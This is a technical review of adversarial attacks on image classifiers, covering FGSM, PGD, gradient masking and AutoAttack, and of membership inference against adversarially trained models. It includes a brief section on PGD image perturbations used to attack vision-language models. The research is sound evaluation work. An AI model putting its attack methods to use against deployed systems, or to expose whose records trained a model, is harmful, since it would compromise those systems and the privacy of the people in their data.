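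Biggio and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files that counted about 100 keywords in each file. Removing an object can break a PDF, so the attack could only add keywords. They measured distance by the number of keywords added and weren't trying to hide the changes from people. Each detector's threshold let it wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless files. A linear support vector machine (an older type of classifier) almost always missed a malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. An attacker who didn't have the detector did only slightly worse by training a substitute on 100 files.

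Neural networks seemed much harder to fool because the attack stopped after a few steps. Their scores were nearly flat away from the decision boundary, so the gradient there was close to zero. Biggio and colleagues then added a second term to the objective, which pulled the file towards regions where harmless files are common. This term gave the attack a direction to follow where the detector's own gradient gave none, and the attack evaded the networks far more often. For years afterwards, researchers repeated the mistake of treating a failed attack as evidence that a network was robust.

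### From a slow search to repeated sign steps

*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the 2013 paper that named adversarial examples, used a different method. For an image $x$ and a chosen wrong label $l$, the paper looks for a small perturbation $r$ by minimizing

$$c\,|r| + \text{loss}(x+r,\, l)$$

while keeping every pixel valid. The optimizer, L-BFGS, estimates the curvature of the function from successive gradients, and the attacker has to search for a suitable constant $c$. This is a minimum-norm attack with no fixed budget.

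The method worked on every image the researchers tried. On handwritten digits, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced one network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51%. But the method was slow, which was a problem because the researchers also wanted to train on the examples. They kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced part of it, and mixed it into the training data. This reduced a small network's error on ordinary digits to below 1.2%, compared with about 1.3% for the best standard techniques.

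Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with FGSM, which needs only one backward pass. They derived it from the view that neural networks behave almost linearly, so an attack that is exact for a linear model should also work on them. With a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, FGSM made one network misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

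FGSM needs little computation, which made it practical to generate new adversarial examples throughout training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a model to minimize the average of the loss on each clean image and the loss on its FGSM version. The error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same size left it between 86% and 91%. However, they measured these error rates with the same one-step attack they had used in training.

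Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated the FGSM step and clipped the image to within $\epsilon$ of the original after each step. They called this the basic iterative method. It starts at the original image and changes each pixel by 1 (out of 255) per step. They set the number of steps to the smaller of $\epsilon + 4$ and $1.25\epsilon$, which gives 10 steps when $\epsilon = 8$.

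They compared the methods on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. FGSM halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest budgets, but increasing the budget to 32 made little difference. The iterative method did more damage at budgets below 48. A targeted version aimed for the class with the lowest predicted probability, to avoid trivial errors such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. It caused the classifier to mislabel most images even with a fairly small budget.

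The name was also in use by 2016, when Carlini and Wagner applied "projected gradient descent" to a gradient step followed by clipping to the valid pixel range. They listed it as one of three ways to keep an image valid and warned that it can work poorly with momentum, because the clipping changes the input in a way the optimizer doesn't account for. Many later papers treat PGD and the basic iterative method as one attack. *AuxBlocks* (Yu, Yu and Li, 2019), for example, replaces the older name with the newer one.

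### What Mądry and colleagues added

Mądry and colleagues credit the multi-step update to *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, another 2016 paper by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio. Even the random start had a precedent, in a one-step attack. Their own contribution was to put attack and defence into one formula and to argue from experiments that PGD solves the attacker's half of it well:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\right]$$

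The inner maximization is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimization is the search for weights that keep the loss low even after the worst allowed perturbation of each record. Problems of this form go back to Abraham Wald's work in statistics in the 1930s and 1940s. Two groups had already applied the idea to adversarial training, but they used one-step attacks, partly because the inner problem looked too hard to solve. One group reported 70% accuracy with a perturbation budget of 0.7. Mądry and colleagues point out that this can't be true robustness, because an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square.

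Adversarial training follows the formula directly. For each batch of images, the developer does the following:

1. Run PGD on every image, using the current weights.
2. Replace each image with the result.
3. Update the weights as usual on the altered images.

For adversarial training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on the 0–255 pixel scale. Each update takes seven extra forward and backward passes, so training takes about eight times the usual computation. They didn't use restarts because each image gets a new random starting point every epoch. Adversarial training can also make it easier to infer which examples were in the training data.

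The table shows how their larger CIFAR-10 network did after three kinds of training.

| Training data | Clean images | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network is the strongest evidence for testing with PGD. If it had been tested only with FGSM, it would have seemed almost perfectly robust, but PGD fooled it on every image. It was even more accurate on FGSM examples than on clean images, because FGSM produces such a narrow range of perturbations that the network had learned to recognize them. FGSM computes these perturbations from the true label, so the network could use them to identify the correct class, an effect researchers call label leaking.

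PGD training gave far better protection but lowered accuracy on clean images by about eight percentage points. It also needed a large network. When Mądry and colleagues tried it on very small MNIST networks, the trained networks predicted the same class for every image.

The robust MNIST network correctly classified 98.8% of clean images and 89.3% of images altered by the strongest attack in the previous section's table. Mądry and colleagues published their code and invited others to break both the MNIST and the CIFAR-10 network.

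Mądry and colleagues also found that the first layer of their MNIST network used only three of its 32 filters, and that each of the three had become a threshold that ignored pixels below a certain brightness. Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so a threshold removes small changes very effectively. But a pixel well below the threshold also has a zero gradient, which gives PGD no direction in which to change it. This may have made the network look more robust than it was to larger or differently shaped perturbations. They found that it stayed fairly accurate under $\ell_2$ perturbations of up to 4.5, which they describe as large enough to confuse a person.

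### Danskin's theorem and why adversarial training works

Step 3 of adversarial training treats the altered image as fixed. In reality the worst perturbation depends on the weights, so a change in the weights also changes the perturbation that the attacker would choose. Danskin's theorem, published in 1967, gives conditions under which the developer can ignore this. Let $\phi(\theta)$ be the loss under the worst perturbation, $\max_\delta \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)$. If a single perturbation $\delta^*$ attains the maximum, then

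$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta\, \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta^*), y)$$

The logistic model from the previous section shows how this works. Its weights are (2, −1), and with a budget of 0.3 the worst perturbation moves the record (0.6, 0.4) to (0.3, 0.7). For any weights $w$, the logit after the worst perturbation is

$$0.6w_1 + 0.4w_2 - 0.3(|w_1| + |w_2|)$$

At (2, −1), the slopes of this expression are 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 for the first weight and 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 for the second. These are the coordinates of the adversarial example, so an ordinary training step on that example follows the gradient of the worst-case loss.

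Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that two of the theorem's assumptions fail in practice. The theorem needs a loss that changes smoothly with the weights, but common network components, such as units that output zero for every negative input, create kinks. They argue that training will practically never land exactly on a kink. The theorem also needs the true maximum, and PGD finds only a local one. They argue that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller set of perturbations, so training on it at least makes progress against that set.

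The second reply is weaker than it sounds, because progress against a smaller set may not lower the worst-case loss. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a case where training on a point that isn't the maximum gives a gradient of zero, so the weights stop changing even though the model is still vulnerable.

A third problem, which went unnoticed for longer, was an error in a corollary by Mądry and colleagues. It stated that a step against the gradient at any worst-case perturbation lowers the worst-case loss. In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) gave a counterexample in which this step raises that loss at any learning rate.

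The trouble arises when perturbations tie for the highest loss. Suppose two do, and the gradients of their losses with respect to two weights are (1, 2) and (1, −2). If PGD finds the first, training moves the weights by $-\eta(1, 2)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The first loss falls by about $5\eta$, but the second rises by about $3\eta$, so the worst-case loss is now higher. Moving only the first weight would have lowered both losses. The original proof showed that the worst-case loss rises when the weights move along the gradient, then concluded that it must fall when they move the opposite way, but in this example it rises in both directions.

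Latorre and colleagues proposed a training direction based on a correct reading of the theorem. On CIFAR-10 it improved robustness faster early in training and was more stable. But for networks with the common combination of ReLU units and batch normalization, PGD training still gave better results, which they say current theory can't explain.

Other theoretical results are also discouraging. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, proved that if attacker and defender alternate best responses, the process may never converge, even for a linear classifier, although a stable and robust solution exists in their setting. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, question the min-max formula, citing its limited results and robust overfitting, in which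 robustness on new images declines as training continues.

The case for adversarial training is therefore mostly empirical. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Danskin's theorem doesn't strictly apply, but finds that the method works well in practice, at least against the type of perturbation used in training.

### Is PGD a universal attack?

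Mądry and colleagues conjectured that a network robust to PGD is robust to every first-order attack, meaning one that relies on gradients of the loss. They compared this with cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can break it. Most machine learning relies on first-order methods, so they considered first-order attackers a natural standard.

The main evidence was their experiment with 100,000 random starts per image. The final losses were tightly clustered, but the final perturbations were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region and nearly at right angles to each other. The loss therefore seems to have a great many separate peaks of similar height.

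This is good evidence that restarting PGD rarely finds a much higher loss. It is weaker evidence about other attacks, because every run used the same method and could have missed the same peaks in the loss. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated higher peaks may exist. The detailed results cover only a handful of images.

Their second piece of evidence has a similar gap. They attacked the robust CIFAR-10 network with Carlini and Wagner's loss in place of cross-entropy, and the network's accuracy was 46.8%, slightly higher than the 45.8% under standard PGD. Changing the loss therefore didn't strengthen the attack on this network. But they used PGD to optimize both losses, so the comparison can't show whether a better optimizer would.

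Croce and Hein's later tests count against the strong form of the conjecture. With first-order attacks, they did more damage than standard PGD by changing the loss, and reached higher losses by varying the step size. The weaker claim that training against PGD gives real resistance to a wide range of gradient attacks has held up much better, though the PGD score overstates that resistance.

The min-max formula guarantees robustness only if someone finds the true inner maximum. If this maximum loss is low enough for every record, no perturbation within the budget can succeed. PGD finds only a lower bound on the maximum, so accuracy under PGD is an upper bound on the model's true accuracy under attack, and a stronger attack can lower the measured accuracy.

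### How PGD overstates robustness

The bound can be very loose if a defence damages the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. This is called gradient masking, and it can happen unintentionally. Biggio and colleagues' PDF detectors are an early example.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, sorts obfuscated gradients into three types and gives a way to overcome each.

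- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because of pixel rounding or numerical errors, for example. The attacker substitutes a smooth approximation of the defence on the backward pass only, a technique known by the initials BPDA.
- Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomize the input or the network, so that each gradient describes only one random draw. The attacker averages the gradient over many draws.
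- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence amounts to a very deep computation, such as one that repeatedly cleans up the image before classifying it. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of a different variable, so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the whole computation.

The paper examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to withstand white-box attacks, but none came with a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. These attacks often use PGD to search for the adversarial example, but give it a better gradient. *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (2019) reports that combining PGD with better gradients reduced many published defences to 0% accuracy.

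A PGD score can also mislead if the gradients come from the wrong model. Mądry and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network was 50.0% accurate under seven PGD steps computed from its own gradients. It was 86.0% accurate, almost as high as on clean images, when the examples were made on a copy of the network trained in the ordinary way. Similarly, Yu and colleagues' defence, which adds extra output branches to a network, scored about 74% on CIFAR-10 when the attack ignored those branches and about 55% when the attack took them into account.

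A tester can detect some of these failures without knowing the cause. A larger budget should never make a model more accurate, since it includes every perturbation the smaller budget allowed. With an unlimited budget the attack should always succeed, because the attacker could replace the image with one from another class. If one large step does more damage than many small ones, the longer attack is probably not working. A model's PGD score is unreliable if it fails any of these checks, though passing them all doesn't prove that the model is robust.

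### Auto-PGD and AutoAttack

PGD can also fail on a model with no unusual defence if the tester chooses a poor step size or the model is so confident that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. Croce and Hein designed their 2020 attacks to avoid both problems and to require the tester to choose only the number of steps.

Auto-PGD starts with a large step of $2\epsilon$ and checks its progress at preset iterations. It halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving, it returns to the best point so far and continues from there with the smaller step. This addresses the problem of not knowing the right step size in advance, which Bertsekas described in 1976.

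For overconfident models, Croce and Hein introduced a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. With the logits sorted from largest to smallest as $z_{(1)}, z_{(2)}, z_{(3)}$ and so on, the loss is

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

They call it the difference of logits ratio. Suppose the true class has a logit of 10 and the next two classes have 7 and 4. The loss is −3/6, or −0.5. If a defence multiplies every logit by 100, the predicted label stays the same and so does the loss, because the factor cancels. The gradient of cross-entropy, however, vanishes, because the second class now has a probability of about $e^{-300}$, which a computer using standard 32-bit numbers rounds to zero.

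AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if all of them fail. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one with cross-entropy and one with the new loss. The third is the fast adaptive boundary attack, a minimum-norm method by Croce and Hein. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help the attack. It doesn't use gradients, so it can still succeed when a model's gradients are useless.

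Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models with AutoAttack. All but one were less accurate under attack than their original papers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points, and several defences gave almost no protection. Many of the original evaluations had used PGD, so the results show how much a PGD score can depend on the tester's choices.

AutoAttack has since replaced plain PGD as the usual way to compare defences for image classifiers. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks models by it, and since 2023 its best CIFAR-10 entries have scored above 70% at the budget of 8/255 that Mądry and colleagues used. That is a large improvement on 45.8%, especially as AutoAttack is the harder test, but more than a quarter of the images are still open to attack, in a task where ordinary classifiers make very few mistakes. A fixed set of attacks can also miss weaknesses specific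 to a new defence, so a careful evaluation adds an attack designed for that defence.

### Tests of vision-language models

PGD remains a common attack on new kinds of model, partly because it needs only a loss and a gradient. For example, vision-language models take an image and a question as input and respond in text. The attacker leaves the question unchanged and perturbs the image, using the gradient of the loss on the correct answer.

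*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* ran untargeted PGD on two vision-language models with public weights, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, and measured how often they still answered questions about photographs correctly. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate on clean images but lost less accuracy under attack, particularly at larger perturbation budgets. The researchers conclude that models with high scores on standard benchmarks aren't necessarily more robust.

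The comparison doesn't firmly establish which model is more resistant. A model that starts with lower accuracy has less accuracy to lose, so a smaller drop need not mean greater resistance. The two models also process images differently, and the same PGD settings may work better against one than the other. Croce and Hein found that a poor choice of step size or loss could distort the results for image classifiers, and the same could be true of the single PGD attack used here.

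## Inferring membership from the model's answers to PGD examples

Adversarial training makes a model harder to fool, but it can also make the model's training records easier to identify. Song and colleagues showed this in 2019, partly with a membership inference attack that uses PGD:

1. Run untargeted PGD on the record $x$, using its true label $y$, to get a perturbed record $x_\text{adv}$.
2. Submit $x_\text{adv}$ to the model and read the probability of the true label, $f(x_\text{adv})_y$.
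3. Guess "member" if this probability is at least a threshold $\tau$.

Suppose a model gives two images probabilities of 0.98 and 0.97 on their true labels, and PGD lowers these to 0.90 and 0.30. It is evidence of membership when PGD lowers the probability only a little. The clean probabilities are nearly equal, but an attacker who sets a threshold of 0.6 on the perturbed probabilities would call the first image a member and the second a non-member. High confidence in the true label means low loss, so this is the loss attack applied to a perturbed record.

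The natural baseline applies the same threshold rule to the clean record and needs only the model's confidence values. *How Does Data Augmentation Affect Privacy in Machine Learning?* (2020) points out that the PGD version also needs white-box access to the target. The attacker must also choose a perturbation budget. Song and colleagues mostly used the budget from the model's training, arguing that a defence shouldn't depend on keeping its settings secret.

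### Why robustness reveals membership

Adversarial training lowers the loss throughout a small region around each training record. It does this for new records only so far as the robustness generalizes, and often it generalizes badly. Song and colleagues tested the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues and found a much larger gap between training and test images under attack than on clean images:

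| | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.99% correct | 87.25% correct |
| After PGD | 96.08% correct | 46.61% correct |

The gap attack infers membership only from whether the model's predicted label is correct. Its accuracy rises from 56.4% with clean images to 74.7% with PGD images.

Song and colleagues also tested whether single records influence a robust model more than an ordinary one. They removed ten CIFAR-10 training images, one from each class, retrained the model and measured how much its confidence on those images changed. They did this six times, covering 60 images, and the changes were larger for the PGD-trained model. The sample is small, and two training runs differ somewhat even on identical data, so part of the change may be noise. Later work with many more models supports the finding.

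### How much the PGD query adds

The table gives membership inference accuracy for ordinary and PGD-trained models. Yale Face has 1,900 training photographs of 38 people under different lighting, and Fashion-MNIST has 60,000 small greyscale images of clothing. The phone-sensor data records people doing six activities, such as walking and sitting.

| Dataset and training | Clean query | PGD query |
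|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 57.43% | 50.86% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-trained | 74.89% | 75.67% |
| Yale Face, ordinary | 55.85% | 54.27% |
| Yale Face, PGD-trained | 61.69% | 68.83% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 57.12% | 50.95% |
| Fashion-MNIST, PGD-trained | 58.32% | 64.49% |
| Phone sensors, ordinary | 55.36% | 55.03% |
| Phone sensors, PGD-trained | 58.29% | 60.13% |

On CIFAR-10, the best attack's membership advantage rises from 0.149 on the ordinary model to 0.513 on the PGD-trained one. Almost all of the increase comes from adversarial training, which adds 17.5 percentage points to the accuracy of the attack that uses clean queries. Switching to PGD queries adds another 0.8 points, so an attacker with only black-box access to this model would lose very little.

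The PGD query matters more on the other image datasets. On Yale Face, adversarial training adds 5.8 points and the PGD query adds 7.1. On Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training adds only 1.2 points and the PGD query adds 6.2, so an auditor who tested only clean images would conclude that the PGD-trained model leaks only slightly more than the ordinary one.

A likely reason for the difference is that clean confidence already reflects much of the robustness gap on CIFAR-10. Song and colleagues compared the CIFAR-10 test images that PGD could make the robust model misclassify with those it couldn't. The vulnerable images tended to have high loss even before PGD changed them, so an attacker could already identify many of them as non-members from a clean query. They did this analysis only for CIFAR-10, so it isn't certain that the link between clean loss and vulnerability to PGD is weaker on the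 other datasets.

On ordinary models, PGD queries make membership inference less accurate. The ordinary CIFAR-10 model misclassified every training and test image after PGD with a budget of 8/255. Its confidence in the true label was low for members and non-members alike, and inference accuracy fell from 57.43% on clean images to 50.86%, close to guessing. The perturbation had removed the small difference between members and non-members that existed on clean images. An attacker can still use PGD on such a model in a different attack, which measures how large a perturbation each record needs to be misclassified.

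A partly robust model can have the same problem. Song and colleagues tested a defence that trains on adversarial examples made with a distance penalty instead of a projection. On CIFAR-10, the resulting model misclassified PGD versions of about 60% of its own training images, and membership inference was less accurate with PGD examples (64.24%) than with clean images (67.16%).

The attacker doesn't need to know the training budget exactly. On Yale Face models trained with a budget of 8/255, the best attack budget was 9/255 for the PGD-trained model and 10/255 for two models trained with other defences. A much smaller attack budget changes the predicted labels of neither members nor non-members, and a much larger one changes the labels of both, so the attacker can't use them to tell the two groups apart.

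### One PGD example for each wrong label

An untargeted PGD example mainly shows how close a record is to one nearby decision boundary. Song and colleagues argued that targeted examples should reveal more, because they probe the boundary with every other class. For each CIFAR-10 image, they ran targeted PGD nine times, once for each wrong label. The model's outputs on the nine resulting examples contain 90 probabilities, which are too many to compare with a single threshold.

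They therefore trained a small neural network for each class to tell members from non-members. They trained each network on the outputs for 500 training images and 500 test images of that class and tested it on the remaining images. For comparison, they used the same 1,000 images to set thresholds and to train networks on untargeted examples. The table shows inference accuracy for five classes and the simple average over all ten.

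| Class | Clean, threshold | Untargeted, threshold | Untargeted, network | Targeted, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.88% | 72.21% | 72.70% | 74.42% |
| 1 | 63.57% | 67.52% | 67.69% | 68.88% |
| 2 | 80.16% | 79.71% | 80.16% | 83.58% |
| 3 | 90.43% | 87.64% | 87.83% | 90.57% |
| 7 | 69.54% | 72.92% | 72.82% | 72.98% |
| Average of ten | 75.1% | 76.7% | 76.8% | 78.7% |

The targeted attack had the highest accuracy in every class, but its lead over the best alternative ranged from 3.4 points in class 2 to 0.06 points in class 7. The class 7 lead could easily be chance, since only 500 test images were left to score. In class 3, clean images did better than untargeted PGD examples and almost as well as targeted ones. Accuracy varied much more between classes than between attacks, with the clean query ranging from 64% to 90%.

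These gains of about two points on average depend on strong assumptions. The attacker needs the model's gradients, nine PGD runs per image, and 500 confirmed members of each class. That is 5,000 members in total, a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set. An attacker without confirmed members could train shadow models, but those would also need adversarial training, which is slow.

### Training budget and model size

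A larger training budget increases the leak. Song and colleagues trained three CIFAR-10 models with different budgets and attacked each one at its own budget:

| Training budget | Test accuracy under PGD | Clean query | PGD query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 82.20% | 64.48% | 66.54% |
| 4/255 | 70.03% | 69.44% | 72.43% |
| 8/255 | 46.61% | 74.89% | 75.67% |

All three models classified at least 96% of their training images correctly under PGD. As the budget grew, the gap between training and test accuracy under PGD widened, giving the attacker a larger difference to exploit. Membership inference also became more accurate as Song and colleagues replaced more of the training images with PGD examples. Querying the model with PGD examples identified membership correctly 66.36% of the time when half the training images had been replaced, and 72.22% of the time when three quarters had been.

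The amount of leakage also depends on whether the model is large enough to fit the perturbed images. Song and colleagues compare adversarial training to adding "virtual training points" around each record. They varied the width of the CIFAR-10 network and found that wider networks were more accurate on perturbed training images and leaked more about the training data. At a budget of 2/255, a network with a width factor of 2 could fit the training data, while a budget of 8/255 required a factor of 8.

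### Verified worst-case predictions

PGD may miss the worst perturbation, so the confidence it finds can be higher than the true minimum. Some defences calculate a guaranteed lower limit on the model's confidence in the true label for any perturbation within the budget, and train the model to raise that limit. Song and colleagues inferred membership from this limit rather than from the confidence on a PGD example. The attacker must run the same verification method the developer used in training.

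The paper's strongest result came from using the verified limit on Yale Face. Against a model trained with interval bound propagation, which tracks the possible range of every value in the network, inference accuracy was 60.45% with clean queries, 66.28% with PGD and 76.05% with the verified limit. The last figure corresponds to an advantage of 0.521, about 4.5 times the ordinary model's 0.117. The verified limit also beat PGD for two other verifiable defences, by 4.1 and 1.4 points.

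Fashion-MNIST was an exception, because verifiable training reduced the leak. Inference accuracy was between 50% and 53% for all three defences, compared with 57.12% for the ordinary model. The defended models fitted their training data poorly, with training accuracy between 75% and 90%, so they behaved almost the same on training and test images.

Song and colleagues tested this explanation by training a small network with one of the verifiable defences on only a fifth of CIFAR-10, which the network could fit. Inference accuracy was 71.50% for an ordinary model and 78.50% for a verifiable model with a budget of 0.75/255. At a budget of 1.5/255, the network fit the data less well and inference accuracy fell to 72.69%.

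Later summaries tend to omit the exception. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) states that all six defences increased the success of membership inference. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the result as a broad trade-off that isn't specific to any one defence. Each of the six did increase the leak on at least one dataset, but the Fashion-MNIST results show that a defence can also reduce it while making the model less accurate.

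### What the accuracy figures leave out

For their main results, Song and colleagues chose each threshold to give the highest accuracy on the same records they were scoring. They call this a worst-case measure of risk, since a real attacker couldn't do it. This choice seems to have little effect on CIFAR-10. When they set thresholds on 1,000 images per class and tested them on the rest, the clean query averaged 75.1% accuracy, close to the 74.89% in the main results. But the images used to set the thresholds included known members of the target's training set, and thresholds from shadow models may be less accurate.

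*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports such a loss for the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA). On models that generalize well, the share of correct flags fell from near-perfect to much lower levels when thresholds came from shadow models and the population contained realistically few members. Adversarially trained models usually generalize worse, so the loss may be smaller for them.

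Relying on average accuracy is a more serious limitation, because an attack can be accurate on average yet identify few members at a low false positive rate. In *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) compared seven attacks on an ordinary classifier for CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Thresholding the loss, which is equivalent to Song and colleagues' clean query, was 75.5% accurate. But at a false positive rate of 0.1%, it identified only 0.14% of members, when guessing would identify 0.1%. LiRA was 80.3% accurate and identified 25.7% of members at the same false positive rate.

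Li and colleagues explain this with memorization scores. A record's score is the drop in the model's chance of classifying it correctly when it is left out of training. Records with high scores are usually atypical, and even after training on them the model is often less confident on them than on typical new images. A single confidence threshold therefore misses the members most at risk. LiRA avoids this problem because it tests each record separately. Song and colleagues' figures show that PGD-trained models behave differently on members on average, but not how many people an attacker could identify with near certainty.

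### Must robust training leak more?

Song and colleagues left open whether the conflict between robustness and privacy is fundamental. Some later work also found this conflict, including *Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training* (2020), which reports a clear positive correlation between the strength of adversarial training and the accuracy of membership inference.

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison using LiRA. For each training method, they trained 128 models, each on about half of 60,000 images, then attacked ten of them and used the others as shadow models. They compared PGD training with two variants. TRADES, one of the six defences Song and colleagues tested, adds a penalty to the loss on clean images when perturbing an image changes the model's output. AWP (adversarial weight perturbation) perturbs the weights as well as the inputs during training. The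 table gives accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack and the share of members LiRA identified at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 members found | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 members found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 8.2% | 0.0% | 34.2% |
| PGD | 38.8% | 23.8% | 16.9% | 68.6% |
| TRADES | 45.2% | 17.9% | 19.7% | 60.2% |
| AWP | 45.9% | 10.6% | 23.9% | 39.9% |
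| TRADES with AWP | 48.8% | 12.4% | 23.3% | 57.5% |

Every adversarially trained model leaked more than the ordinary one, so Song and colleagues' main finding holds under a stronger attack. But among the adversarially trained models, PGD training gave the least robustness and the largest leak. Song and colleagues reported a similar case for CIFAR-10. Their PGD-trained and TRADES models had almost equal test accuracy under attack, 46.6% and 46.5%, but the PGD query was right 75.67% of the time on the PGD-trained model and 67.08% on the TRADES model.

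Robustness and leakage therefore don't have to rise together when the training method changes. But Li and colleagues found that, with the method fixed, a larger budget generally increased the leak, at least up to 8/255. Their case for AWP is also limited. On CIFAR-10, AWP's leak varied so much between models that it may be no higher than the ordinary model's. On a third dataset, which contains house numbers, AWP leaked less than PGD training but was also slightly less robust.

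Li and colleagues also looked at which records adversarial training exposes. For individual CIFAR-100 images, they plotted the confidence of models that had trained on the image and models that hadn't. For a typical picture of a raccoon, the two sets of values overlapped under ordinary training and separated under adversarial training. For an atypical picture of a camel, they were already far apart under ordinary training, and adversarial training made little difference. The extra leakage thus largely affects records that would have been fairly safe in an ordinary model.

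The theoretical case against a necessary trade-off comes from Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*. Hayes studied a linear classifier with two classes. Every coordinate of a record follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ and a mean of $\mu$ in one class and $-\mu$ in the other. Hayes measured leakage by the loss gap, the average loss on new records minus the average loss on training records, and derived it exactly for ordinary and adversarial training on $n$ records. Dividing the adversarial gap by the ordinary gap gives

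$$\frac{r_\text{rob}}{r_\text{std}} = e^{-n\epsilon(\epsilon+2\mu)/2\sigma^2} + e^{\,n\epsilon(2\mu-\epsilon)/2\sigma^2} - 1$$

A ratio above 1 means that adversarial training leaks more. With $\mu = \sigma = 1$ and ten training records, the ratio is about 42 for a budget of 0.5. For a budget of 2, it is almost zero, so the robust model is far more private.

This proves that adversarial training doesn't always increase the leak, but the cases where it doesn't are unusual. The two class means are $2\mu$ apart in each coordinate, so a budget of $2\mu$ is enough to turn a typical record of one class into a typical record of the other. No classifier should ignore a change that large, and Hayes accepts that such examples may deserve a different label. For any smaller budget, the second term grows with $n$, and adversarial training leaks more once there are enough records, which takes only two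 with a budget of 0.5.

In Hayes's experiments on CIFAR-10, which used a realistic budget of 8/255, the result depended on training set size. With 200 to 500 training images, robust models resisted membership inference better than ordinary ones. With larger training sets, both kinds of model leaked less, but leakage fell faster for ordinary models, which ended up more private. Robust models were therefore more private only with datasets much smaller than those normally used to train image classifiers.

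In *DeMem*, Luo and Li (2024) note that nobody had proved the trade-off to be inevitable, and give evidence that developers can reduce it. They modified PGD training to penalize large differences in loss between records. On CIFAR-10, the share of members that LiRA identified at a false positive rate of 0.1% fell from 20.3% to 12.4%, while accuracy under attack fell by only 0.9 points. On CIFAR-100, the share of members identified fell much less, from 67.2% to 64.7%.

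Whether a better method could remove the extra leak depends partly on what causes it. *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning* (2024) attributes it to the overfitting of robust models. If that is right, training that generalizes better should also leak less. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) supports this. Narrowing the gap between training and test performance consistently made attacks less successful, and modern data augmentation made them up to 100 times less effective.

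Other results suggest that overfitting is only part of the cause. Across CIFAR-10 models trained with different kinds of data augmentation, Li and colleagues found that the accuracy gap correlated at 0.71 with the success of a simple confidence attack, but at only 0.22 with the success of LiRA. Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues note in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) that even models that aren't overfitted can reveal a small subset of their training records. A robust model with a small average accuracy gap could therefore still expose some of the people whose records it was trained on.

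The dispute extends to model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs recognizable training data, such as a face. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) describes earlier tests in which adversarially trained models leaked far less than expected from their robustness. It uses adaptive attacks to argue that the trade-off is more general than those tests suggested. Inversion and membership inference exploit different kinds of leak, so a model can resist inversion and still reveal whether an example was in its training data.

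In *SoK*, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) survey how defences against one risk affect other risks, and conjecture that overfitting and memorization together explain these interactions. In their framework, adversarial training helps a membership inference attacker by increasing the difference between the model's outputs on members and non-members. But it also moves the decision boundary away from most training records, and records far from the boundary tend to be less exposed to membership inference.

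## Inferring membership from how hard a record is to perturb

To infer whether a record was in the training set, an attacker can measure how hard it is to change the model's prediction for that record with PGD. Training lowers the loss on members of the training set, and PGD perturbs inputs to raise that same loss, so predictions for members should usually be harder to change. Confidence on PGD examples, by contrast, reveals little about the training data of an ordinary model.

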